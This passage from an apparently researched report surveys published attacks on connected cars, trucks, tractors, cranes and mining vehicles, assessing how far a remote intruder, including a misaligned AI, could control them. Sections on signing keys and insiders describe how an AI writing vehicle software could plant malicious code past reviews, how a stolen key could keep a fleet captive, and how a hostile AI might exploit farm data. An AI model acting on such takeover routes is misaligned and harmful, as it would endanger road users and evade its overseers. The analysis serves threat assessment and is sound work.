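Miller complained in 2019 that hardly anyone apart from Keen had done similar work, even though more than 300 pages of methods had been published. The closest recent counterpart is an attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf by PCAutomotive, a security firm in Budapest. Evdokimov and Motspan (2025) presented the work at the Black Hat Asia conference as *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf*. The team developed the attack on a test bench built with parts from eBay and a local scrapyard before trying it on a complete car.

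The researchers got in through a flaw in the entertainment system's Bluetooth software. The attacker had to be near the car while someone inside had the menu for adding a new phone open. The car then completed the pairing without asking anyone to confirm it. The researchers thought radio interference could get a driver to open the menu, so they rated the user interaction the attack required at about half a click.

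The attacker needed to be near the car only once, to exploit a short-range flaw. The team then altered the software that the entertainment system loads at start-up, so that they kept access after a restart. From then on, they sent commands from long range over the car's own mobile connection.

Unlike the Jeep, the Leaf had a separate gateway that filtered messages, but its list of permitted messages was too broad. A wide range of diagnostic messages could pass from the entertainment side to the chassis and driver-aid networks. The team observed Nissan's own diagnostic equipment in use to learn which of those messages moved parts of the car.

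*Hackers Manage To Take Control of Nissan Leaf's Steering Remotely* (Glon, 2025) describes a demonstration in which two researchers rode in a Nissan Leaf while a colleague sat at a laptop elsewhere. The colleague tracked the car by GPS, recorded the conversation inside and played it back through the speakers. The colleague then sounded the horn, folded the mirrors, ran the wipers and yanked the steering wheel, all of which also worked while the car was moving.

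PCAutomotive did not demonstrate control of the Leaf's brakes, although press accounts differ on this. TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* includes braking among the functions that attackers could control, while newmobility.news' *Hackers gain remote control of 2020 Nissan Leaf, including steering* reports that they could not control braking or throttle. The researchers' slides support the second account, listing commands for the mirrors, door locks, horn, wipers, lights and steering wheel but none for the brakes or accelerator, so "fully control" is wrong. The brakes were not necessarily safe, since the gateway passed diagnostic messages to the chassis network and another team might find one that worked on them.

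The steering result on the Leaf is also limited. The slides list a single command for the wheel, next to the commands for the horn and the lights. On the Jeep, Valasek and Miller could choose how much turning force to apply and in which direction. The published Leaf command seems to trigger a movement of the wheel rather than let an attacker steer around a bend, although a sudden jerk of the wheel could still cause a crash.

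PCAutomotive sent its findings to Nissan in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them the following January. In September 2024 Bosch, which supplied the entertainment system's software, told PCAutomotive that Nissan had not told it about the flaws. When the work became public in 2025, Nissan declined to describe its countermeasures, and PCAutomotive had not heard of a patch.

### The Volkswagen ID.4

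The same firm, now called PCA Cyber Security, later hacked an electric Volkswagen. The team again got in through Bluetooth, according to Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen*, a 2026 article that draws on reporting in The Times. An administrator account with no password and two other flaws then let the team go deeper into the system.

They turned up the heating, ran the wipers and worked the sunroof. They also tracked the car as it moved, read text messages and contacts on a connected phone, and recorded a conversation through the emergency-call microphone. Cybernews reports no control of the steering or brakes, and Volkswagen said that there had never been any risk to the safety of its customers or vehicles. Volkswagen was using "safety" narrowly, since a stranger could track the car and listen in, but the published evidence supports its claim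 as far as control of the car's movement is concerned.

An attacker would have to come within Bluetooth range and get someone to accept the pairing. The 2011 experiments suggest a way around both conditions. The researchers wrote a harmless-looking phone app that attacked the car when its owner's phone connected. Someone who could infect phones over the internet would not have to send anyone near the cars, because the drivers' own phones would deliver the attack. Whether this would have worked on the Leaf or the ID.4 is unknown.

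Volkswagen took 18 months to begin sending out fixes for hundreds of thousands of cars. Danila Parnishchev, who leads security assessment at PCA, called this alarmingly slow at a time when AI is speeding up the discovery of bugs. Servers can be repaired faster than cars. In the same month, for example, two other carmakers learned of server flaws that let researchers track, unlock and start vehicles, and fixed them within about two hours.

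### A truck and its logging device

Trucks have a different entry point, the electronic device that American law requires most long-distance trucks to carry to log the driver's hours. The device connects to the truck's internal network to detect when the engine is running. It only needs to read data, but many such devices can also send messages.

In 2024 Jake Jepson, Rik Chatterjee and Jeremy Daily of Colorado State University tested a common logging device that had a Wi-Fi network with a predictable name and a weak default password, and that accepted new software from anyone who had logged in. On an empty airfield, they drove a car alongside a 2014 Kenworth truck fitted with the device and moving at about 20 miles an hour. Within 14 seconds, and without any action by the truck's driver, they had connected to the device, replaced its software and begun to send messages that made the truck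 slow down.

Slowing a truck belongs to the stop grade, and the attackers had to be close by. But the attack is easier to extend to many vehicles than the Leaf attack. Different makes of truck use largely the same message format on their internal networks, so an attacker has less to learn for each new model. Trucks also park next to each other, and the Colorado team warned that one infected logging device could search for others within Wi-Fi range and infect them. The infection could then spread through a fleet at a truck stop without a central server.

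### From one car to many, and from a jerk to a journey

All these teams chose their targets. Valasek and Miller picked the Jeep because it looked promising, and they warned that other makes were not necessarily safer. A team that works on a car for a year and fails has little to present at a conference. The published successes, which cover only a handful of models, therefore can't be used to estimate what share of cars on the road could be taken over with the same effort.

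Moving from one model to another also takes work. Valasek and Miller needed a year to learn which messages controlled the Ford and the Toyota, and they worked out only a few for the Jeep. The way they broke into the Jeep also worked on many other Fiat Chrysler models, but they had not tested steering or braking commands on those. A worm released in 2015 would probably have let its operator control the radios in hundreds of thousands of vehicles but the steering in far fewer. All of these experiments mainly required time and expertise. Capable AI systems could reduce the need for both, but they can't extend the range of a Bluetooth signal across a country.

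The people in these experiments also cooperated. Greenberg knew the researchers would attack the Jeep, and the riders in the Leaf were colleagues of its attacker. Nobody was trying to block the attackers' access, and after a failure the teams could stop, repair the car and start again, as PCAutomotive could on its bench. An attacker who wanted thousands of strangers' cars to act together would find some parked in basements with no signal and others running different software versions.

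No team drove a car along a road remotely. The Leaf team had the car's location, a microphone and one steering command. A GPS position can show which road a car is on, but not whether a cyclist is in front of it. Someone who turns the wheel with only this information can cause a crash but has very little control over where it happens.

| Vehicle and date of test | Entry | Grade of control shown | Conditions |
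|---|---|---|---|
| Probably a Chevrolet Malibu, 2010 | Cable in the diagnostic port | Stop, trigger; some effect on brakes | Attacker inside the car |
| Same research groups, 2011 | Flaws in CD player, Bluetooth and telematics unit | Read, stop, trigger | Telematics route worked at any distance |
| Ford Escape and Toyota Prius, before 2015 | Cable | Parts of drive: steering, braking, acceleration | Attacker inside the car; only in some circumstances |
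| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Service with no login; gateway chip without code signing | Read, stop, trigger; some steering | Any distance within the US; brakes and engine only at low speed, steering in reverse |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2016 | Cable | Wheel jerked and parking brake applied while moving | Attacker inside an unpatched car |
| Kenworth truck, 2024 | Weak default Wi-Fi password on a logging device | Stop (slowed the truck) | Attacker driving alongside at about 20 mph |
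| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | Bluetooth flaw, then the car's mobile connection | Read, trigger; wheel yanked while moving | Attacker nearby once, with the pairing menu open; no brakes or accelerator |
| Volkswagen ID.4, reported 2026 | Bluetooth flaw; administrator account with no password | Read, trigger | Bluetooth range and an accepted pairing |

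## Audits of the servers behind whole fleets

The teams that took over single cars had to learn each model's internal messages first. An intruder on a fleet server can skip most of that work, because the carmaker has already written the software that finds each car, wakes it and sends it commands in a form it will accept. One flaw there can expose every connected car of a brand. But the intruder can give only the commands the server was built to send, which on an ordinary car don't include steering.

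### A default password at two carmakers

In early 2026, the security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry examined two car brands' phone apps and found that both relied on the same commercial login software. The vendor tells customers to remove or protect the software's administration console before they go live, but neither carmaker had done so. According to Cybernews' *Two carmakers breached with “admin” password*, the console still accepted the factory username and password, both "admin", and the researchers found a way past the firewall in front of it.

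They then changed the email address and password on a test account and logged in through the ordinary app. As the owner could, they could now see the car's location and condition, control its locks, horn and hazard lights, and start and stop the engine remotely. A server can accept a command that the car never carries out, so they had the owner stand beside the car and watch. Shah unlocked it, started it, stopped the engine and locked it again. The owner's app kept working throughout, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* adds that an intruder could have diverted the app's notifications away from the owner's phone.

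In July 2026, Shah found a separate way into one of the carmakers' Australian systems, starting from a number plate. Developers had left administrator credentials in code that outsiders could read, and the Australian login let users skip the second identity check. *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra helped Shah by searching for unlisted functions on the server and finding one that could overwrite any customer's password.

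The researchers published both audits on 7 November 2026 without naming the brands. Both carmakers had fixed the login servers about two hours after hearing of the problem. The two-hour figure does not cover the Australian flaws. Tom's Hardware describes those as patched, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that Shah's own post does not say so.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Shah and Curry could steer, brake or accelerate. They had an owner's app, which doesn't have those controls.

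They wrote that they could have opened a session for any customer on the affected servers. They inferred this from tests on cars that they owned or had permission to use, and the inference is strong because the servers handled every customer's login in the same way. Nobody has tried to unlock a million cars in the same minute, and it is less certain that this would have worked, because a carmaker may notice the surge of commands or limit how fast its servers send them.

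### Staff portals, dealers and suppliers

Curry had been finding flaws of this kind for years, often in systems that car owners never see. According to *Hacking Subaru*, the first target in November 2024 was the Subaru owner's app, which was well protected. Curry and Shah then found a website for Subaru staff. Anyone who knew an employee's email address could reset that employee's password, and the second identity check ran only in the visitor's browser, where the visitor could remove it.

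The staff site covered practically every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. For one 2023 Impreza, it held about 1,600 positions from the previous year, each accurate to within five metres. A friend agreed to a test and sent the researchers a number plate. The researchers added themselves as authorised users of the friend's car and unlocked it, and the friend received no message about either step. Subaru fixed the flaw about 16 hours after the first report.

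Earlier that year, Curry and three others found they could do much the same to Kias through the company's dealer system. According to VicOne's *Now-Patched Kia Vulnerabilities Could Have Allowed Remote Control*, the attack took half a minute, starting from a number plate, and Kia had fixed the problem by August, after a report in June. In The Hacker News' *car hacking*, the researchers say the attack worked on any car with the right hardware, whether or not the owner paid for the connected service. SecurityWeek reported that in 2025 another researcher, Eaton Zveare, used a different carmaker's dealer portal to transfer a friend's car to a new account, after which the ordinary app could track it, unlock it and start the engine.

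When a supplier makes the same mistake, it can affect several brands. *Hackers Could Remotely Unlock and Start Connected Cars Through SiriusXM Vulnerability* (Stumpf, 2022) describes a platform that the satellite radio company SiriusXM runs for carmakers. The platform needed only a car's identification number to authorize a command. Curry confirmed the flaw on Honda, Acura, Nissan and Infiniti cars, four of the 11 brands SiriusXM listed as customers.

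In all these audits the researchers could start an engine, but that did not mean they could drive the car away. Stumpf thought that doing so without a key was very unlikely. Kowatek's *Millions of Subarus could be remotely unlocked, tracked due to security flaws* says that a thief would still have needed a separate way to defeat the immobiliser, which stops a car from leaving without its key. An AI with no accomplice could unlock the car and start its engine, but unlike a thief, it would have nobody in the driver's seat to try to drive it away.

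The quick repairs show that companies can act fast once a researcher reports a flaw, which is encouraging for anyone worried about an AI keeping control of a fleet. Companies could take much longer to notice an intruder who reports nothing. Curry points out that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car in California without setting off an alarm, because such lookups are part of the job. Lookups by an intruder using that employee's account would look much the same.

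### What 413 reported flaws can tell

Audits like these come from a few people who choose their own targets. Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden looked for a broader pattern in a study published in the *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026. They collected automotive records from January 2022 to September 2024 from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws, and checked them against other security sources. They sorted the resulting 413 flaws by the software affected, severity and the stage of development at which each arose.

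The largest group, 36.2%, was in external applications, meaning phone and web apps, cloud services and fleet management systems. TSN's *Не лише двигун і гальма* lists processor-based and embedded systems in the car next (23.5%), followed by telematics (14.8%) and simulation software used only by engineers during development (8%). The large share for external applications is consistent with the Chinese competition data described earlier, in which cloud platforms were the largest group.

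Basu and colleagues also compared their records with a study of flaws from 2010 to 2019. External software accounted for about a seventh of the flaws in that study, and Amar Ujala's *आपकी कार कितनी सुरक्षित?* reports that the share has since risen to about 40%. This is slightly more than 36.2%, apparently because the comparison uses the older study's categories. Part of the rise must reflect how few cars had apps in 2010. The share of flaws rated critical also rose, from 5% in an earlier study to 16%, according to New Atlas' *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*.

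None of these figures measures how many cars someone could hack. According to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*, Basu stressed that a reported flaw may not be usable from a distance or lead to the driving controls. Only 17 automotive flaws from the period appear in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The database also contains only flaws that people find and disclose. Shah and Curry's discovery at the two carmakers would not be in it, because the fault was in how the companies had set up their servers and so received no database number, according to *Хакеры получили доступ к аккаунтам владельцев двух автобрендов* (2026). A count based on the database therefore includes bugs that could at worst crash one car's radio, but can miss a server mistake that exposes whole brands.

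PCA Cyber Security, the firm behind the Leaf and ID.4 experiments, counted 265 new automotive flaws in the first quarter of 2026, 105% more than a year earlier (Lagonsin, 2026, *Automotive cyber vulnerabilities surge 105%, PCA says*). PCA sells security services, and more searching would raise the count even if the software stayed the same.

### From the server to the engine

An intruder who wants more control than the app allows has to change the software in the car, which the maker's update system is designed to do. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes a remote audit in which the Russian security company used this route against an unnamed carmaker. Its researchers broke into a contractor's public website, found passwords there, and used them to reach the servers that manage the cars' telematics units. They found a command for updating those units and used it to upload modified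 software. From a telematics unit they reached the car's internal network and then the engine and transmission.

Kaspersky says that an attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while the car was moving, and that the flaws exposed all of the maker's connected cars. If so, this is the most serious server audit yet published, because an attacker could have reached a whole fleet and had some control over the cars' motion. But the source is a press release that describes no test on a moving car, does not mention steering or brakes, and does not explain how the researchers got past the gateway, if the car had one. It supports "stop" for a whole fleet and a dangerous kind of "trigger", but does not show that anyone could drive the cars.

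The modified software should never have run. In a well-designed system, an update passes through six stages, and what an attacker gains depends heavily on which stages they control.

Engineers at a carmaker and its suppliers write source code, which a build server turns into software that the car's control units can run. Someone who controls the build server can add code before the maker signs the result, so the altered software will carry a valid signature. Automotive IQ's *Quantitative Analysis of Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Native OTA Pipelines for Software-Defined Vehicles* finds the highest density of usable flaws in build systems, software stores and update servers, which companies sometimes treat as office IT rather than safety equipment. Researchers have broken into such systems at least once. Curry's *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* reported flaws at many brands, and ReversingLabs'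 *Researchers exploit gaps in vehicle software supply chain* explains that the ones at Mercedes-Benz led to the company's build automation, its cloud control panels and a system for communicating with customers' cars. The researchers did not report altering any car software, and the build servers they reached may have had nothing to do with brakes.

The maker signs files with a private key that it keeps, and each car stores a matching public key that can check signatures but not make them. Taking a car apart therefore doesn't let an attacker sign anything. An intruder who steals the private key can sign files even after the maker has removed their access. A careful maker keeps the key inside a hardware device that signs files without revealing it. An intruder may still get the device to sign a malicious file, but only while they have access to the building or network.

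Update servers store the signed packages and decide which cars should get them. An attacker who controls these servers but lacks the signing key can see what software each car runs, withhold repairs, and offer the wrong package, though the car should refuse it. They cannot create a package that the car will accept. Someone who steals only the key can sign any package but still needs a way to deliver it to each car. An attacker with both can create packages that the cars will accept and send them to the whole fleet.

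*Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) describes the hardware security module, a protected part of a vehicle control unit's chip that stores keys and checks signatures separately from the main processor. With secure boot, the unit checks its software again at every start, before running it, so tampering with the stored copy also fails. If a unit skips these checks, anyone who can reach its update function can install what they like. The Jeep's gateway chip had this weakness, and the unit in Kaspersky's audit evidently did too. A signature shows who released the software, but that software may still contain a bug that lets an intruder take control while it runs. The intruder then usually has to break in again after a restart.

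To install an update, the telematics unit or gateway passes the package to the control unit that needs it, usually while the car is parked. An attacker who has taken over the telematics unit or gateway can interrupt the installation and leave the car unable to start, which faulty updates have also done by accident. Installing the attacker's own software on the brake control unit is harder if that unit checks signatures itself, and on many cars only a garage can update it.

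A car needs to be able to roll back to its previous software when an installation fails. An attacker can abuse this by sending an old version that the maker signed but that contains a security hole the maker has since fixed. The usual defence is a stored version number that the car does not allow to decrease. Medam and Bruce call version control and rollback protection essential for the security module's own software, which also needs fixes over the life of a car.

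### The signing key and the insider

Most of these stages let an attacker read data or stop operations. The signing key is different because a valid signature is the car's only evidence that new software comes from the maker. Anyone who can produce one can rewrite the software on any control unit that accepts updates under that key. Makers can limit the damage by using separate keys for separate models and units, or by leaving some keys with the brake supplier.

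Even so, a key doesn't give an attacker a driving program, and many ordinary cars couldn't run one. Driverless taxis are much more exposed because they already have the sensors and the program, and their operators change that program by sending updates. An attacker who could sign and deliver an update would not need to drive the cars remotely, because the altered software could choose where they went.

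Recovery from a stolen key can also be slow. Medam and Bruce note that cars stay in use for 10 to 20 years, while the first code a chip runs and the root keys it trusts often cannot be changed after manufacture. Control units can revoke some keys, but they have little secure memory and a fixed number of slots. A maker that lost a key near the root might have to shut its update servers, ask phone companies to block traffic and call cars into garages. Malicious software already in the car could block the maker's later updates. This is one of the few ways an intruder could plausibly keep control of a fleet after the attack became known.

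An insider engineer with permission to submit code or approve a release passes every check without stealing anything, because the checks are part of a system built to deliver that engineer's work to the cars. The usual defences are to require a second person's approval, keep logs that the engineer cannot edit, and send each update to a small number of cars first. Starting with a few cars works well against mistakes but is a poor defence against code that behaves normally until a chosen date.

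For a misaligned AI, the insider's position may be easier to get than the key. A carmaker that lets AI agents write its software gives them that position. Shulman makes the same argument on a larger scale, that AIs could make robots vulnerable by designing their software. Requiring a second approval would still help if the reviewer were a person who understood the code, but much less if it were another copy of the same AI. No published audit has tested this on vehicle software.

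Contractors add more ways to reach a fleet's servers. Kaspersky's researchers started at one contractor and found another's credentials along the way. New Atlas reports that an outside vendor's cloud credentials also led to the exposure of about 800,000 Volkswagen Group cars' locations online in 2024.

### UN Regulations 155 and 156

International rules cover cyber security (Regulation 155) and software updates (Regulation 156). Authorities enforce both through type approval, the process of approving a model for sale, so a maker that fails to comply can lose the right to sell that model.

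Regulation 155 requires a vehicle's maker to run a certified system for managing cyber risk, from the vehicle's design until after its sale. The maker must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, including those from suppliers and from the servers that support the vehicles, and show what it has done about them. After the sale, it must watch for attacks, respond to them, and report to the authority at least once a year.

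Regulation 156 requires a similar management system for updates. The maker must protect updates against tampering, record which software each type of vehicle runs, check that a new version will work with the rest of the car, and tell the owner about the update. If an over-the-air update fails, the car must return to its previous version or go into a safe state. Neither regulation specifies a signing design or where to keep the signing key.

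The rules have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, according to Cybellum's *State of Automotive Cybersecurity 2022* (2022). Most cars on the road are older than that. The United States does not apply the rules. Its road safety agency instead publishes guidance that recommends layers of protection and designs that can recover from an attack.

David Brumley, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that Regulation 155 changes much in practice. He told Help Net Security in *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025) that carmakers "boil R155 to a report that's written, not action", and that their developers often don't really know what the standards contain. He said Audi shipped cars containing software with well-known flaws until at least 2024. Brumley also runs a company that sells security testing, so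 he has a commercial interest in this view. The two audits that Shah and Curry published in November 2026 can't show whether he is right, because they covered cars in the United States, Canada and Australia. That would take a similar audit of a European fleet whose maker has passed both approvals.

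## Security tests on farm and construction machines

The researchers who broke into carmakers' servers could not steer the cars, because those servers have no steering command. Automatic steering for tractors looks more promising for an intruder, because software turns the wheel and the system gets data and updates over the internet. But researchers have tested far fewer tractors than cars, and fewer construction machines still. SAE International's *Keeping industrial vehicles secure in a digital landscape* (2026) cites the 2010 car experiments and the Jeep attack as evidence that industrial machines are open to attack.

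### An add-on steering kit

A farmer who can't afford a new tractor can add automatic steering to an old one. An advertisement for one version of a popular kit, *FJ Dynamics AT2 MAX, Lenksystem*, lists a touchscreen terminal, a satellite antenna with a tilt sensor, a motorised steering wheel, a steering angle sensor, and a main switch that turns the system off on public roads. The kit steers along a planned line much like a built-in system, but none of these parts controls the accelerator, gearbox or brakes. Someone who took over the kit might be able to turn a moving tractor but could not make a parked one move.

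Felix Eberstaller and Bernhard Rader of the security firm Limes Security presented an attack on the AT2 kit at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Their talk was called "Tracking the Tractors: Analyzing Smart Farming Automation Systems for Fun and Profit". f0rw4rd's *Talks & Presentations*, a page by the project's lead researcher, says the flaws affected more than 46,000 tractors worldwide.

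The kits and their maker exchange messages through a broker, a server that passes data and commands between devices. The maker's own report, FJDynamics' *External Penetration Testing Vulnerability Remediation Report* (2025), says this server did not restrict access properly. An outsider could read data from other people's kits, including their GPS positions, and send commands to every connected device. The report lists no prerequisite for this attack, so an intruder could carry it out from another continent.

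The report doesn't list the commands or say whether the kit accepts a remote lock. If it does, an outsider could presumably have locked every connected kit, which would have switched off the automatic steering but left drivers able to steer by hand. A lock on the tractor itself is more serious. Precision Farming Dealer's *Study Warns Agriculture Isn't Safe from Cyberattacks* mentions a case in which John Deere disabled machines that Russian soldiers had stolen from one of its dealers in Ukraine.

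ThreatBeat's *Hackers make hay?* reported that the researchers could "take full control over any of them". The maker's report is narrower. It mentions steering as a possible effect of a different flaw, an outdated Android system on the terminal that let anyone within Bluetooth range run their own software. The lead researcher's page goes further, including system manipulation and remote control among the effects. It also lists a news article headed "Smart Tractors Vulnerable to Full Takeover" and a live demonstration in Austria in June 2025. Neither the page nor the maker's report describes an outsider steering a moving tractor, so full control seems to be an inference from access to the terminal.

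Altered software might well have been able to control the steering. The terminal did not check signatures on new versions of its app, and FJDynamics' upgrade instructions for some kits show that an over-the-air update can also cover the control unit and the steering motor. According to the report, though, an attacker had to intercept the kit's communications to exploit the missing signature check. Doing that to 46,000 tractors is much harder than sending a message through an open server. Even a successful attacker would have seen only the tractor's position on a map, not the field around it. The driver could take back control by turning the wheel, or reach for the main switch.

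FJDynamics planned to finish the server fix on 23 July 2025, about two weeks before the talk. The new apps followed on 28 July, and customers had to install them with help from the company's agents. As with the Jeep, one central change could protect every machine from the long-range attack, but repairs to the machines themselves took longer.

### John Deere and Case IH

The best-known claims about hacked tractors come from 2021. An Australian researcher using the pseudonym Sick Codes and nine others had spent six months examining two of the largest makers, John Deere and CNH (Case New Holland), which owns the Case IH brand. At the DEF CON conference that August, Sick Codes said the group could log in as any user of Deere's Operations Center, the web platform where farmers plan and monitor work, and "run any farm off the road". The news site Vice reported that the group had obtained a signing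 certificate for Deere's single sign-on system, which lets staff use one login for all the company's software.

*Being “root” on two Agriculture Companies (in Good Faith)* (Sick Codes, 2021) lists flaws at Deere and CNH that the companies had fixed by the time it was published. The flaws were in web services, including customer login pages, a supplier invoice system and a database for booking demonstration machines. At CNH, an exposed monitoring server in Brazil let an outsider take over the session of anyone logged in to one of the company's websites. When a farmer complained in the comments that the group had closed loopholes people used to avoid Deere's authorised repairs, Sick Codes answered, "None of the bugs we reported were in the machines".

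Accounts differ on what this access would have allowed. Root (2021) wrote in *Farm equipment security at DEF CON 29* that the web flaws gave direct control over the machinery. Deere told Vice that none of the issues would have affected machines in use, and denied that they had given access to customer accounts. CNH did not comment. The group stopped after getting the login keys and reported no test on a tractor, so there is little evidence for the claim about running farms off the road.

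They also warn, more plausibly, that a false work plan might make a sprayer put far too much chemical on a field. Someone logged in as a farmer could presumably send such a plan, since the farmer can send work plans to machines. *Investigating The Implications of Cyberattacks Against Precision Agricultural Equipment* (Freyhof, Grispos and colleagues, 2025) examines a hypothetical attack of this general kind on a fertiliser applicator. Such an attack could ruin a crop without the attacker steering anything, but it would be of little use to an AI that wanted physical force, because the tractor would still go where its driver took it.

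Shutting down the platform would have a limited effect. Sick Codes told TechNadu that if the Operations Center went offline for a few hours, a tractor would recover once it reconnected. Farmers also have keys to their tractors, whereas a server failure at a car-sharing company may leave nobody able to unlock its cars.

In 2022 Sick Codes returned to DEF CON and played a farm-themed version of the video game Doom on a jailbroken Deere touchscreen. Farm Equipment's *6 Things Dealers Need to Know* (2022) explains that the jailbreak took months of trial and error, involved soldering parts onto the circuit board, and gave full access to the display's operating system. Sick Codes thought someone could turn it into an easier tool, but only for people with physical access to the display. The jailbreak was partly meant to show farmers that they could take control of equipment they owned.

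Deere replied that the work had required lasting physical access and had never put a customer's machine at risk. Julian Sanchez, the company's director of emerging technology, told SDxCentral (2022) that the software is more locked down the closer it is to the machine. The two years of findings fit that description, since the group could attack the web services remotely but needed a soldering iron to break into the display. They don't prove it, because the group never tried to reach the display through the web services.

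Deere has since put more effort into finding flaws. In September 2022, it would not tell Tech Brew how many rewards it had paid to outside researchers (*John Deere's digital embrace puts a spotlight on its cybersecurity practices*, 2022). John Deere's *Hacker Heroes* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the company had paid more than $1.5 million since 2022 and received over 2,500 submissions. These figures are probably weak evidence about tractors, because John Deere's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* appears to exclude "John Deere machines or equipment" from public testing. However, one researcher quoted by the company said Deere welcomed findings on everything it makes.

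The company does let invited students attack real machines. IPM Newsroom's *College students hacked into tractors. Manufacturers wanted them to do it* describes two dozen students at Iowa State University in 2025 learning to connect to a tractor's control units. The training is useful and may well expose weaknesses, but it starts with a cable connection, so it doesn't show what a remote intruder could do.

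A newer worry concerns the machines' modems. In September 2026, TVN24's *Chiński sprzęt rolniczy. Analitycy ostrzegają przed zagrożeniem* reported a warning from the Coalition on Secure Technology, which campaigns about Chinese technology, that China makes about 70% of the mobile network modules in connected machines. The group was mainly worried about spying on British harvests. The article also quotes unnamed experts who think Chinese state hackers could easily take over the modules, but it describes no test. A flaw in a common module could affect machines from several brands, though an intruder would still have to get from the modem to the steering.

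### Cranes, excavators and haul trucks

Many crane operators stand on the ground and work the crane with a handheld or waist-worn radio controller. In January 2019 the security company Trend Micro published tests on controllers from seven makers. Some receivers accepted a recording of an earlier command, and others accepted forged commands. With permission, the researchers used these weaknesses to move full-sized cranes at working sites. They could also keep a crane halted by repeating the emergency stop signal.

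An attacker can't reach this kind of radio link over the internet. They have to be within range, or somebody has to leave a small connected transmitter near the site. Trend Micro also found that an attacker might infect the computer that technicians use to program the controllers, much as car researchers infected a garage's update tool in 2011. That attack could start from far away, but the altered software would reach only the controllers that technicians connected to the computer. *An SDR Based Cybersecurity Verification Framework for Smart Agricultural Machines* extends radio testing to remotely controlled farm machines, using software-defined radio, in which a program rather than fixed circuitry shapes the signal.

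Most excavators have an operator in the cab and no remote control. A small number have the equipment for remote operation, including cameras and valves that respond to electronic commands. In 2019, the Korean company Doosan operated an excavator in Korea from a trade fair in Munich, more than 8,000 kilometres away. An intruder who took over a console like the one in Munich would have the drive grade of control and a live view, a combination that none of the car experiments achieved. To take over a console that controls one machine by short-range radio, the intruder would again need to be on the site.

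Driverless haul trucks carry ore around open-pit mines, and the largest take loads of 300 tonnes or more. A central system assigns their routes over the mine's own wireless network, and each truck is designed to stop if it loses contact. *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (2024) draws on research by Gaber and colleagues into how safety and security affect each other in these fleets. The paper describes this research as highly relevant to forestry, where heavy machines also depend on wireless links in remote places.

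A private network may still have a path to the internet. The mining company Rio Tinto supervises driverless trucks in north-western Australia from an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, so some connection must carry data between the two. An intruder would need to enter the company's office systems, cross into the mine's control network, and then issue routes that the trucks accept. Criminals have often broken into the office systems of industrial companies, but nobody is known to have completed all three steps and taken over a haul truck.

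An intruder who took over the central system would gain more than a car thief with a laptop, because the system already directs dozens of trucks at once and the trucks drive themselves. The trucks' obstacle sensors would still stop them for anything in the way unless the intruder also altered the software on board.

The table separates long-range access from access that needs someone nearby. The entries for excavators and haul trucks describe how such systems usually work, because no security test of either is available.

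| Machine | From the internet | Only from nearby or by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor with an AT2 kit, before the 2025 fixes | Positions of connected kits; commands to all of them | Attacker's software on the terminal by Bluetooth, possibly affecting steering |
| Deere and Case IH machines | Web accounts and company data (2021, fixed) | Full access to a Deere display after altering its circuit board (2022) |
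| Crane with a radio controller | No direct route; possibly through an infected programming computer | Movement and emergency stop |
| Ordinary connected excavator | Location, fuel, hours; on some models a restart lock | Movement, from the cab |
| Remotely operated excavator | Movement, if the console uses a connected network | Movement by short-range radio, on other models |
| Driverless haul truck | No direct route; possibly through the company's office systems | Routes, from inside the mine's network |

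### Which machines would be worth taking

A loaded driverless haul truck can hit with far more force than anything on a public road, and nobody is in the cab to brake. But only a few thousand of these trucks exist, mostly at mines far from any town. A truck that left the pit would have to get past earth banks and gates, and could go no faster than about 60 kilometres an hour. It would most likely hit mine workers or other trucks. An attacker could do a lot of damage to one company this way, and could perhaps interrupt the supply of a metal if enough mines used the same software.

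Excavators are more widespread and often stand in cities, next to buildings and gas mains. They move at about walking speed. A tower crane stays in place, but it can drop a load on people below. Trained people are usually near both machines and would notice a strange movement and know how to stop it, for example with a stop button.

Tractors are the most numerous of these machines, and they can use ordinary roads. Until recently, one could assume that a driver was in the seat. Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* describes a kit that makes certain Deere tractors driverless. Staff at a remote centre step in when, for example, a coyote or an irrigation pipe blocks the way. A fast satellite link connects the tractor to its supervisors, according to SpaceWar, and people can trigger its emergency stops on the machine, remotely or from a phone. ASME's *Driverless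 Tractor for Hands-Off Farming* reports that Deere's own driverless model can work for up to 10 hours before refuelling. These machines are much more useful to an intruder than a tractor with an add-on steering wheel, because software controls the speed as well as the direction and the nearest person may be in another field.

Driverless tractors are still rare, and they work in isolated places, which gives an intruder more time but leaves less to hit. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that one shared password gave a researcher control of every active Yarbo garden robot, each weighing over 200 pounds. No comparable case has been reported for a full-sized driverless tractor.

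Many farm machines work where there is no reliable mobile signal, which makes it hard to send them software fixes or watch for attacks, according to a paper by the security company NCC Group, summarised by SecurityBrief Asia. Poor coverage also hinders an intruder who needs a live connection, but it doesn't stop malicious software that is already on board. Such software could stay there for a long time, because tractors and implements can remain in service for 20 to 40 years, often after the maker has stopped supporting them.

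Moving the machines may be the least useful thing most attackers could do with them. NCC Group's *Agricultural Machinery Cybersecurity and Operational Resiliency* stresses that a failure during planting or harvest can cause huge financial losses, so a criminal who can only stop the machines could already extort their owners. Munro (2025), in *Exploiting AgTech connectivity to corner the grain market*, argues that just by reading the yield figures that combine harvesters send to their makers, someone would have an early view of the world's crop and could profit from grain futures. A hostile AI short of funds might well prefer trading on this data to driving the machines.

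### Digging a trench with a stolen excavator

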